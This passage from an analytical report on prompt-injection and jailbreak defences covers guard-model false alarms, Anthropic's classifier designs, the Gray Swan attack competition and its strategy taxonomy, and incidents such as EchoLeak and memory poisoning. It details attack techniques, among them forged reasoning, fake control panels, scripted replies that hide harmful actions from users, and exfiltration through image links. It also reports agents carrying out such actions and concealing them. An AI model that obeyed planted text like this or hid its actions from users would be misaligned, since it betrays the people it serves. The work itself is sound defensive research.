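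A filter may also be able to read less text at once than the model it protects. In the INFUSE tests, the guard models had context windows of 8,000 tokens, while one of the agents they protected had a window of a million. A developer can split a long document and check each part, but this raised false alarms in Liu and colleagues' tests. An instruction split across two parts may also look harmless in each.

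A filter can process every word of a text and still lack the context needed to recognize an attack. Anthropic's first system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Cunningham and colleagues found that some attackers got past the input classifier by scattering a request through harmless material, and past the output classifier by having the model disguise its answer. Some disguised answers made sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier did not receive.

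Disguises can make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but only 49% with one of these attacks and 32.3% with another. The researchers were still concerned, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces performance less.

### Ten hostile documents in 100,000

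Even an accurate filter can produce alerts that are nearly all false. Suppose a company's guard model checks 100,000 documents a day, and 10 of them are hostile. It catches 95% of the hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are made up, but the first two are plausible for a company that handles a lot of ordinary mail.

On an average day, the filter catches 9.5 hostile documents and flags about 1,000 harmless ones. The general formula for the share of alerts that are real is

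π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

where π is the share of documents that are hostile, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. Here it gives 0.94%, or about one real alert in 106.

Even a filter that caught every hostile document would raise the share of alerts that are real to only 0.99%, because the false alarms come from the other 99,990 documents. If the company wants half of its alerts to be real, it needs a false alarm rate of about 0.01%.

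The company could raise the threshold, but would then miss more attacks. The first row below is the original example, and the other two use made-up rates for higher thresholds.

| False alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms a day | Hostile documents caught | Hostile documents missed | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 100 | 8 | 2 | 7% |
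| 0.01% | 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 33% |

At the lowest threshold, reviewing one day's alerts would take a person about 34 hours at two minutes each. If the software blocked flagged documents automatically, employees would lose about 1,000 legitimate documents a day and would probably ask for the filter to be turned off. At the highest threshold, reviewing the alerts takes half an hour, but half of the attacks get through.

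Information about the sender can also help, since it changes π for that sender's documents. A filter could use a lower threshold for mail from unknown addresses than for mail from colleagues. Anthropic says it considers signals of how trustworthy an account is as part of its effort to block fewer legitimate requests to Claude Opus 5 and 5.5.

The example also assumes that the detection rate stays at 95%. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tests the filter and revises the text to try to lower that rate.

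### Classifiers that work against jailbreaks

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers show that guard models can do well against the universal jailbreaks they were built to stop, which get detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions on a subject. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that a non-expert trying to make a chemical or biological weapon would need reliable help with many steps.

The first test used a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants could earn up to $15,000 by getting answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, no participant got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

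Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports a test of an improved version that refused less than the earlier one. The classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts against Claude from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was within the margin of error for a sample of 5,000 conversations, and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

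In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. None of the 339 participants got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automated grader gave participants feedback and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

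### The 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. They then reduced the computation required by adding a lightweight first stage that checks all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because each one only triggers a second check.

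The first stage of the final system is a probe that reads the activations Claude already computes while writing its answer. At each token, the probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a small separate classifier.

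Each training example is labeled harmful or harmless as a whole, but the probe has to judge it token by token. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one may turn harmful. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give that paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful. The researchers therefore average the probe's score over 16 tokens to get *z*ₜ, and weight each position in training in proportion to e^*z*ₜ. A harmless opening with a low score then has little effect on training, while a high score in a harmless exchange has a large effect, which strongly penalizes false alarms.

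When the probe's score is high enough, the larger classifier evaluates the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. The probe's and classifier's errors were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so each could correct some of the other's. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often when used alone.

The table shows how well four designs withstood people's attempts to break them. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The cost column compares each design's extra computing with the first design's.

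| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Extra computing | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system greatly reduces the extra computing required, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all requests.

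Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals from the original system's 0.38%. But the first row of the table, which uses the researchers' own version of the older design, shows a refusal rate of 0.073%. From that baseline, the drop is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

The improvement in security is also less certain than the rates suggest. If the final system were only as secure as the two-classifier design, testers would have found about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is weak evidence that it is more secure. At the first design's rate, they would have found about 3.7. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of testing the final system. Nobody found one in the two-classifier design's own test either, but outside experts later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

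### Would the same method stop planted instructions?

Both papers test jailbreaks that seek information about weapons, so they leave this question open. There are several reasons to expect less success.

The classifiers screen for forbidden subjects, which a constitution can describe fairly well. Planted instructions have no common subject. One may be about an invoice and another about a software version, and the guard model would have to let through thousands of legitimate messages about both.

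A hijacker also needs much less from the model than someone attempting a universal jailbreak, which has to produce many detailed answers. A filter can miss some of those answers and still stop the jailbreak, but Marvin's attacker needs only one tool call. If a filter missed each hostile email with an independent 5% probability, an attacker who sent 20 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one past it.

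Disguising the text may also interfere less with a hijacker's goal. A model that reasons badly because of a disguise gives poor answers about chemistry, but it may still be able to forward an email, which takes hardly any reasoning. No study cited here has measured this for planted instructions.

Parts of the method should still be useful. Reading the question and answer together helped catch disguised answers, and a guard for Marvin could compare the owner's request, the email and the proposed tool call in the same way. Anthropic already uses probes to check tool results for injected instructions. Collecting the training examples is harder. Developers can write a constitution that forbids all help with acquiring restricted chemicals, but they can't forbid all mailbox forwarding, since an owner who is changing jobs may want it.

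## What patterns do the attacks follow?

Developers need examples of a type of attack to train a guard model to recognise it, but real attackers rarely publish theirs. Much of what researchers know about how people write planted instructions therefore comes from competitions. One of the largest is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which the security company Gray Swan runs with help from AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses its first round, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes.

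### How the competition worked

In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools such as a mailbox or an online shop. In 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer through screenshots. Each scenario gave participants a conversation already under way, one place to insert text, and a harmful action to make the agent take. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controlled a marketing email and tried to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

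In all but seven scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to hide the attack. Ordinary code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the answer on one to three criteria. One criterion was always that the answer showed no awareness of the planted text. Some scenarios also required the agent to give the user a false explanation. The seven exceptions checked only the action, and two other scenarios checked only the answer.

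Participants had advantages that most real attackers lack. They could read the whole conversation before writing anything, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Marvin's attacker can't see the owner's request or the other emails. Gray Swan also asked companies to turn off any external filters, and most of the models ran without reasoning before they answered. But participants could insert text only once per attempt, so they couldn't escalate over several turns.

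### How often the attacks succeeded

Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3.2% of the total. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the main results, and on Opus 4.5 in 13.

Newer models have since replaced these. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). By autumn, fewer than 1% of attacks reused from the arena worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, but *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that new adaptive attacks still succeed.

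Dziemian and colleagues describe the original rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants knew so much about their targets. But the rates are averages that include every failed attempt by a beginner. An attacker who reuses text that has already worked can succeed much more often, as the researchers found when they reran successful attacks on other models.

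More capable models weren't consistently safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking scored similarly on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI, the American institute that took part, therefore recommends comparing models' security directly.

### Twenty-seven strategies

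The researchers used a language model to describe the tactics in each attack, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. They grouped similar descriptions, condensed the groups into 27 strategies, and labelled every attempt with the strategies it used. The table sorts 24 of these strategies into families. Each percentage is how often attempts using that strategy succeeded.

| Family | Strategies and success rates |
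|---|---|
| Imitating the model's reasoning | Fake reasoning, 4.3%; telling the model not to think critically, 4.1% |
| Imitating format or roles | Fake markup, 4.0%; a tool call written into the text, 3.8%; fake conversation turns, 3.7%; forged tool results, 3.7%; a fake system prompt, 3.6% |
| Claiming authority | Claims that other people approve, 3.5%; overriding the rules, 3.4%; posing as the user or an administrator, 3.4% |
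| Changing the situation | A simulation, game or story, 3.7%; a new identity for the model, 3.3% |
| Applying pressure | Reward or punishment, 4.0%; urgency, 3.3%; emotional appeals, 1.6% |
| Making the harm part of the job | A fake error with a repair procedure, 3.7%; a professional or technical justification, 3.5%; legitimate-looking surroundings, 3.4%; a supposed step towards the user's goal, 3.1%; redefined terms, 1.9% |
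| Controlling the answer | A scripted reply, 3.9%; an order to act silently, 3.0% |
| Disguising the text | Encoded or hidden text, 3.4%; a change of language, 1.9% |

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, offer an explanation for why there are so many strategies but relatively few families. An attacker who wants a particular action can keep the request the same and change six other things: how the instruction is given, where it seems to come from, how easily a filter can read it, the reason to comply, the situation, and the form of the answer. They compared this list with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classification schemes. About half the categories described at least one of the six, the rest concerned other matters, such as the attacker's goal, and none required adding a seventh. They still consider the list provisional because it rests on a simplified picture of how models decide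 what to do.

### Imitating the model or its software

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and then acts on its conclusions. If it mistakes an attacker's text for its own reasoning, it may accept the attacker's conclusion without checking it. When Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to the planted command that most models had ignored in the web page test, the attack succeeded between 56% and 70% of the time on every model tested.

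Most models in the competition had reasoning switched off, so Dziemian and colleagues weren't sure that fake reasoning would still work with it switched on. Ye and colleagues' results address this doubt because their models did reason before answering. The probe measured stronger internal signals of reasoning for the forgeries (79%) than for the models' real reasoning (68%).

Other attacks appear authoritative by imitating the format around the model's text, such as the role markers that Chang and colleagues studied. Forged tool results work similarly, because an agent has to rely on tool results to do its work. Fake markup was one of the three most successful strategies against both the GPT and Claude models.

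### Invented rules, games and threats

Some attackers disguise planted text as a new official protocol or operating standard that replaces the existing rules. Models learn to put their developer's rules above other instructions, so they may give the same priority to text that looks like one of those rules. Agents also often have to follow real policies that they find in the files they read.

An attacker can also tell the model that it is in a simulation or a game, without changing its rules. Damianakis and Psounis suggest that this works because a model's judgments about what it should do depend partly on its role as an assistant. Models are good at role play, so planted text can replace that role with one in which the harmful action seems to have no real consequences. But the tools still act on the real world, so a model that opens a garage door in the "simulation" opens the actual door.

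Models can't spend points or suffer a fine, but promises and threats can still influence them, possibly because they learn from text written by people, who respond to both. Dziemian and colleagues group this strategy with social engineering, the manipulation of people through pressure or plausible stories. Models also seem to differ in the kinds of pressure they respond to. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), which presents a set of tests for web-browsing agents, reports that GPT-5 was most often misled by claims that other people had done the same thing or by appeals to consistency, while DeepSeek-R1 was most often misled by claims of authority.

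Attackers can also disguise the text so that filters and people are less likely to notice it but the model can still interpret it.

### Making the harm part of the job

Planted text may also present the harmful action as an ordinary step in the user's task, such as a repair after an error. It does not have to cancel the user's request or claim special powers, so it can be hard to distinguish from useful information. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than simple commands to override instructions.

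Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) studied this family of attacks in a controlled test at Amazon, reported in *Beyond Instruction Override*. In one case, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the user tells it to base the refund on the order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer wants $1,074.99 and controls only the evidence submitted with the claim. The researchers changed only how the planted text justified the higher refund, and kept the task, the source of the text and the harmful outcome the same.

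One version asked for the higher refund. Others invented a refund policy, warned of bad consequences, claimed the system couldn't process a smaller refund, reinterpreted the figure in the record, or said the higher refund was already authorised. The researchers built 90 cases along these lines and tested five models. On average, false rules, false limits on the available actions and false claims about the current state all succeeded more often than plain requests.

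False claims about the current state were also harder to filter out. A defence that looks for and removes planted instructions cut the success rate of plain requests to 2.4%, but false claims, which may contain no instruction to remove, still succeeded 12.1% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues therefore define an attack by what its source has the authority to decide. The buyer has no authority over the size of the refund, so a false figure in the buyer's evidence counts as prompt injection. If the user had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, the buyer's evidence would have been the right source, and a lie in it would have been ordinary misinformation. This definition gives a clear answer in the test cases because the users name the source to trust in their requests, which real users often don't do.

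### Why the rates don't rank the strategies

The competition's table is a poor basis for ranking strategies, because 24 of the 27 rates fall between 3.0% and 4.3% and an average attempt used about four strategies. When an attack with fake reasoning succeeded, for example, its fake markup or scripted reply may have been the cause.

The choice of target could easily produce larger gaps. Suppose two strategies have no effect. Participants use the first on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 80% of attempts and on Opus 4.5 in the rest. The proportions are reversed for the second. At those models' overall success rates, the first strategy would appear to succeed 6.9% of the time and the second 2.1%. The competition hid the models' names, but participants could still notice which models were easier to attack and focus on those.

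The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a strategy could also have a high success rate because the few experts who favored it were skilled in other ways. The rate for emotional appeals, at the bottom of the table, is based on only about 18 successes.

A better test changes one thing at a time, as Zhang and colleagues did with their refund claims and Ye and colleagues did with the style of their forged reasoning. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which an instruction succeeded 60% of the time when it claimed authority and 25% when its wording was neutral. With only 20 trials of each, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.054). The success rates for helpful wording and a persona were also within 15 percentage points of the rate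 for claiming authority, so claiming authority may not have been unusually effective.

A strategy's popularity is no better a guide to how well it works. Damianakis and Psounis compared attacks from 13 research test sets with attacks from LLMail-Inject, an earlier competition in which people tried to get past the defences of a simulated email assistant. The percentages show the share of attacks that used each technique.

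| Technique | Research test sets | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a trusted format | 35% | 76% |
| Disguising the text | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Changing the situation | 14% | 4% |

Only about 2% of distinct LLMail-Inject submissions achieved their goal, so the last column mostly shows failed attempts. It is still useful to developers, because a defence tested only on the research sets would have faced few of the techniques people chose when they had a defence to beat. The gap between the research sets and the LLMail-Inject submissions may be smaller for other kinds of agent, as LLMail-Inject involved only email.

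### Hiding the attack from the user

People who use an agent often read only its final answer, because the full record of its tool calls can be long. In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. A planted comment gets the assistant to post a one-star review and then tell the user that the five-star review is up, so the user has no reason to check.

Participants got agents to hide attacks in two main ways. Some told the agent to act silently, and others dictated the answer it should give. A scripted answer may also leave the model less room to refuse or ask the user a question. Attacks with scripted answers succeeded more often (3.9% compared with 3.0%), but that comparison has all the problems already described.

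Models that took a harmful action did not always hide it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those its answer also met the criteria for hiding it. Opus 4.5 met those criteria in 23.7% of the attempts in which it took the action. Its published rate of 0.5% counts only attempts that met both conditions, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

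Even that could be an underestimate, because participants saw the agent's answer before deciding whether to submit an attack for scoring and had little reason to submit one the agent had already revealed. An attack the user discovers can still do damage, because the user can't take back a file the agent has already sent to a stranger.

In the competition, a language model judged only whether the agent's answer gave the attack away. The competition didn't test whether a person reviewing the tool calls, or software monitoring them, would have noticed. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian's (2026) summary for Gray Swan's website, therefore slightly overstates the research when it says that it measured whether attacks go undetected. Gray Swan sells this kind of monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in the problem as well as expertise in it.

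### Templates that work in many places

Some successful attacks were nearly identical. Dziemian and colleagues found them by turning each successful attack into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning and linking attacks whose lists were very similar. They called a group of linked attacks universal if it covered at least three scenarios. The word has a different meaning in "universal jailbreaks", the attacks that Anthropic built its classifiers to stop.

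They found five such groups. The largest had 63 attacks built on one template and covered nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios. In this template, the attacker claims that the model is inside a simulated environment and presents a fake control panel, so that the instructions look like settings with priority over everything else. This combines a change of situation with an imitation of a trusted format. Adapting the template to a new scenario took only small wording changes.

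The other groups were smaller. One, which covered eight scenarios and five models, used formal documents that claimed to replace the normal guidelines. Another used lines and symbols to make its rules look important. A third gave the model a fake ethical setting that changed how it should interpret its rules. The last began with harmless material, such as a job application, and then moved to the attacker's instructions.

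The 63 attacks can cover at most 63 of the 189 combinations of 21 scenarios and nine models, so "universal" doesn't mean that the main template worked everywhere. The paper also doesn't report how many times the template failed. One participant wrote all 63 attacks, so the wide coverage partly reflects that person's persistence.

Dziemian and colleagues think the template exploits weaknesses in how developers train models to follow instructions, and CAISI suggests this as a possibility. Such weaknesses would explain why the same text works on models from different companies. Because the template changes little between versions, defenders could train a filter to recognise it. An attacker could respond by keeping the idea and rewriting the text.

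### Why attacks on strong models travel further

After the competition, the researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran each against the original models and two others. Only 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that wasn't in the competition, was vulnerable to 16% of them.

An attack's success rate on other models depended heavily on which model it had originally beaten. The 44 attacks in the collection that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on other vulnerable models 25% to 64% of the time, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

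Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on strong models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. A simpler possible explanation is that every attack has a strength and every model a resistance, and an attack works if its strength exceeds the model's resistance. An attack that beats the most resistant model would then beat all the others, while most attacks that beat the least resistant model would fail against the others. This would produce the same asymmetry even if all the attacks exploited the same weakness.

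The choice of scenarios may also contribute, since participants beat Opus 4.5 in only about a third of them, and those may have been easier to attack on every model. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which would make attacks seem to transfer more readily. These tests ran each attack only once per model, and many attacks failed when repeated, even on the model where they had first worked.

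Research on jailbreaks gives some support to the idea that strength matters. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times each on 20 open models. They measured a prompt's strength by the average harmfulness and usefulness of the answers it produced. To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which prompts each model represented as close neighbours. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of neighbouring pairs, the similarity of the models is

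|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

which is 1 when the models have exactly the same neighbours and 0 when they share none. Jailbreaks were more likely to transfer if they were strong on the first model and if the two models were similar. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why attacks on Opus 4.5 work on Qwen3 VL but not the reverse. Strength could, if only strong attacks get past Opus 4.5. Planted instructions may behave differently, though, since the study covered only jailbreaks.

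The asymmetry affects how a company should test its model. Attacks collected from weaker models may all fail, which would give a false impression of safety. Even a few attacks that beat a stronger model would be a much harder test. Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open models, and only the British and American institutes received the full collection. A company with a weaker closed model therefore didn't receive the 44 attacks on Opus 4.5, though many of them would probably have worked on its model.

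## What has happened in deployed products and on the open web?

The people who attacked agents in Gray Swan's competition had permission, prizes and a full view of the conversation. It is harder to find out what attackers do to real products, partly because news reports often mix up three kinds of evidence. In a demonstration, researchers show that an attack works on a product, usually using their own accounts. Hostile text on a live website shows that somebody has prepared an attack, but not that any model obeyed it. Confirmed harm means a real person or company suffered from an attack. The Twitter bot of 2022 is a mild example, because strangers got it to embarrass the startup that ran it.

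### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office programs, answers an employee's questions using the emails and files that the employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending the employee a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack step by step, based on Aim's report. The email stays in the inbox until the employee asks Copilot a question that seems related to it. Copilot then retrieves the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email lead Copilot to pick out the most sensitive details in its context window and put them into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's app tries to load the image, it sends the address, including those details, to the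 attacker's server.

Reddy and Gujral call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to click on anything, but it works only if the employee uses Copilot and Copilot's search selects the attacker's email. In principle the email could expose anything the employee could open, but each leak would contain only what Copilot had retrieved for that answer.

Microsoft had three protections that should have stopped the attack.

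| Protection | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier for planted instructions | Block emails that contain orders to Copilot | The instructions looked like a business request to the person receiving the email |
| A filter on Copilot's answers | Remove links to outside websites | The filter covered the usual way of writing a link but not an alternative one |
| A list of approved sites in the browser | Stop the app from loading images from unknown sites | The list included a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch outside addresses itself |

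The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer gave no hint of an outside source. At most, the employee might have noticed what looked like a broken image.

Of the three protections, only the classifier had to interpret the email's meaning. The other two were ordinary software with gaps in their rules, and a list of approved sites protects users only if those sites are safe.

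Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft had started on a fix by April 2025 and finished it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to install anything. The public learned of the flaw on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. These scores measure how much damage an attack could do, not whether one has happened.

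The only known use of EchoLeak was Aim's own controlled test, and Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers. EchoLeak therefore counts as a demonstration, although Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from a production AI system, which could suggest a real theft.

Microsoft's statement deserves some weight because the company runs the service and can search its records. But outsiders can't check those records. A victim would have seen almost nothing wrong, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody else found the flaw before May.

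ShadowLeak was a similar flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that browses the web and writes reports. If a user had connected Deep Research to Gmail, hidden text in an email could make it collect private information from the inbox and visit a web address containing that information. Deep Research ran on OpenAI's servers, so the visit might never appear in the records of the user's browser or their employer's security software. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that this finding, too, wasn't evidence of a campaign with victims.

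### A faked click in Claude for Chrome

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes four pieces of research from July 2026. One is about Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic browser extension that can read and act on web pages for the user.

The company Manifold Security found that another browser extension could start any of nine built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome by faking a click. The browser marks such clicks as artificial, but Claude for Chrome didn't check for the mark. TechRadar reports that the tasks include reading Gmail, checking Google Calendar and changing sales records in Salesforce.

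Anthropic wrote the nine tasks, so the attacker doesn't write a prompt. Claude receives a legitimate request that the user never made. The attack is more like a link that fills in a chat box than an instruction hidden in a web page, and training the model to ignore planted instructions wouldn't help.

The Next Web writes that any extension a user installs can do this, but The Hacker News (2026) writes that the extension must already be able to run a script on claude.ai. By default, the user also has to click an approval box before the task runs. The flaw has a severity score of 7.7 with that box and 9.6 if the user has allowed Claude to act without asking.

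In May 2026, Anthropic had already stopped other extensions from sending their own prompts and limited them to the fixed tasks, as part of its response to an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed. Manifold says it reported the faked clicks to Anthropic that month and that they still worked in the current version on 7 July. According to OffSeq, Anthropic acknowledged the report and is tracking it as part of a broader issue. Arntz (2026), in *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, recommended turning Claude for Chrome off on computers with sensitive accounts until Anthropic released a fuller fix.

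Versions of the same extension from before January 2026 had an earlier flaw, which BeyondMachines traces to old copies of another company's software that were still online. An attacker could have used one of these copies to run code on an Anthropic web address, and then used Claude to read the victim's private documents or send email as the victim.

### One email and a lasting memory

The memory attack in The Next Web's survey is an indirect prompt injection. Researchers connected an agent to a test inbox and sent emails to that inbox from an account they controlled. The emails got through the normal spam filters, and in more than half of cases the agent saved the attacker's instructions to its long-term memory without telling the user.

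*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) tests this kind of attack with working email accounts and real models, which Forcepoint's travel demonstration didn't include. The attacker can send one email and can't see inside the agent. The attack counts as a success only if the email gets a false fact or preference into the agent's memory, the agent's reply to the user doesn't mention it, and it changes what the agent does later.

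The researchers built 108 cases and kept 56 of them for the final test. The attack succeeded in 49 of those 56 cases (87.5%) against OpenClaw, a personal agent, running on GPT-5.4, and in 40 (71.4%) against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code and running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also worked on two other personal agents and on a different kind of memory store, and it remained effective against several types of defence.

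This partly fills the gap Chu noticed in April 2026, when no benchmark tested attacks that persist across sessions, but it is still a demonstration on test inboxes.

### Altered models and changing connectors

The other two studies in the survey concern what a company installs, rather than what its agents read. Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep altered a freely downloadable model so that it would write code with a hidden security hole. The work took about an hour, cost less than £75 and needed only ten poisoned training examples. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents for their backdoor, but they trained their models from scratch, while the Semgrep team started with a finished one. An attacker would still have to persuade a company to download the altered model.

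The security company PromptArmor studied connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack. The rate in the title of PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* is for all the connectors combined. Over six weeks, it amounts to about 6,700 changes across the 2,517 connectors that The Next Web says the company tracked, or fewer than three per connector on average. Of those connectors, 63% didn't change at all.

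Suppliers added 1,686 tools to connectors that were already in use and rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. Dropbox's connector grew from eight tools to 24, including four that can destroy data. None of the original eight could. PromptArmor didn't report an attack here, but an employee who approved the original Dropbox connector had approved something much less dangerous than the current version.

The Next Web argues that all four pieces of research expose the same flaw, and that in each case the model works as intended while the software around it fails. That describes the faked click well, but not the memory attack, in which the model followed instructions from a stranger's email, or the Semgrep experiment, in which the model itself was the problem. A company that fixed one of the four vulnerabilities would still be exposed to the others.

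### Two searches of the public web

In the same week of April 2026, Google and Forcepoint each published a search for instructions planted on live websites. Google used Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion pages each month.

Google's researchers first searched for well-known phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the pages they found were harmless, because articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. They then had Gemini judge whether each suspicious passage seemed out of place on its page, and people checked the results. Most of the planted text fell into six categories.

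| Purpose | What the text was meant to achieve |
|---|---|
| Prank | Make the assistant change its tone |
| Helpful guidance | Add useful context to a summary |
| Promotion | Get the assistant to recommend one business over others |
| Keeping AI agents away | Stop agents from reading the site, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading |
| Theft | Get the assistant to reveal private data |
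| Destruction | Delete all the files on the user's computer |

Google labels only the last two categories malicious. It found few attempts at theft, and the example it gave seemed to be a website owner's experiment. The attempts at destruction were simple and, in Google's view, unlikely to succeed. Researchers had published more advanced methods of stealing data in 2025, but Google found no significant use of those methods.

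Google reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the archive. A month with 3 billion pages would be expected to contain 50% more malicious cases than a month with 2 billion, even if they were no more common. The rise may be real, but the published figure isn't enough to determine how large the problem is or how fast it is growing.

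The search could also find only certain kinds of attack. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, so it would never include an email like the one in EchoLeak. The search would probably also miss planted false statements.

Forcepoint searched for similar phrases and published ten examples. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani says two were attempts at financial fraud, which isn't among Google's categories. One gave agents complete instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and the other directed them to a donation page. Of the other eight, one gave a command to delete files, one asked for a secret access key, and one gave instructions to visit a site's administration page. Two tried to make AI systems refuse to discuss a page, and two promoted a website or its author. Sewani thinks the last may be a test of which AI systems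 respond.

Sewani treats all ten as attacks, but some look more like jokes or protests. One of the texts meant to silence an assistant suggests writing a poem about corn instead. Another includes a request to credit the site's author and use the word "cows" repeatedly. The page with the request for the access key also has an order not to reveal "the flag", the term hacking contests use for hidden text that players have to find, so it may be part of a game.

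Sewani also writes that every case ends with a real-world action, but doesn't describe any agent that took such an action or name a victim. The PayPal instructions show only that somebody wrote a payment request for agents.

The same wording appeared on several sites, which Sewani takes as a sign of organised tools. Website owners copying a joke from one another could also explain it. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

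### Scam pages written for machines

Some of the hostile text comes from fraudsters. In December 2025, Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, reported a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. According to Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), the page also contained hidden text for AI systems that check advertisements, claiming that a compliance team had already approved the advert, much like the false approval in the pump supplier's brochure.

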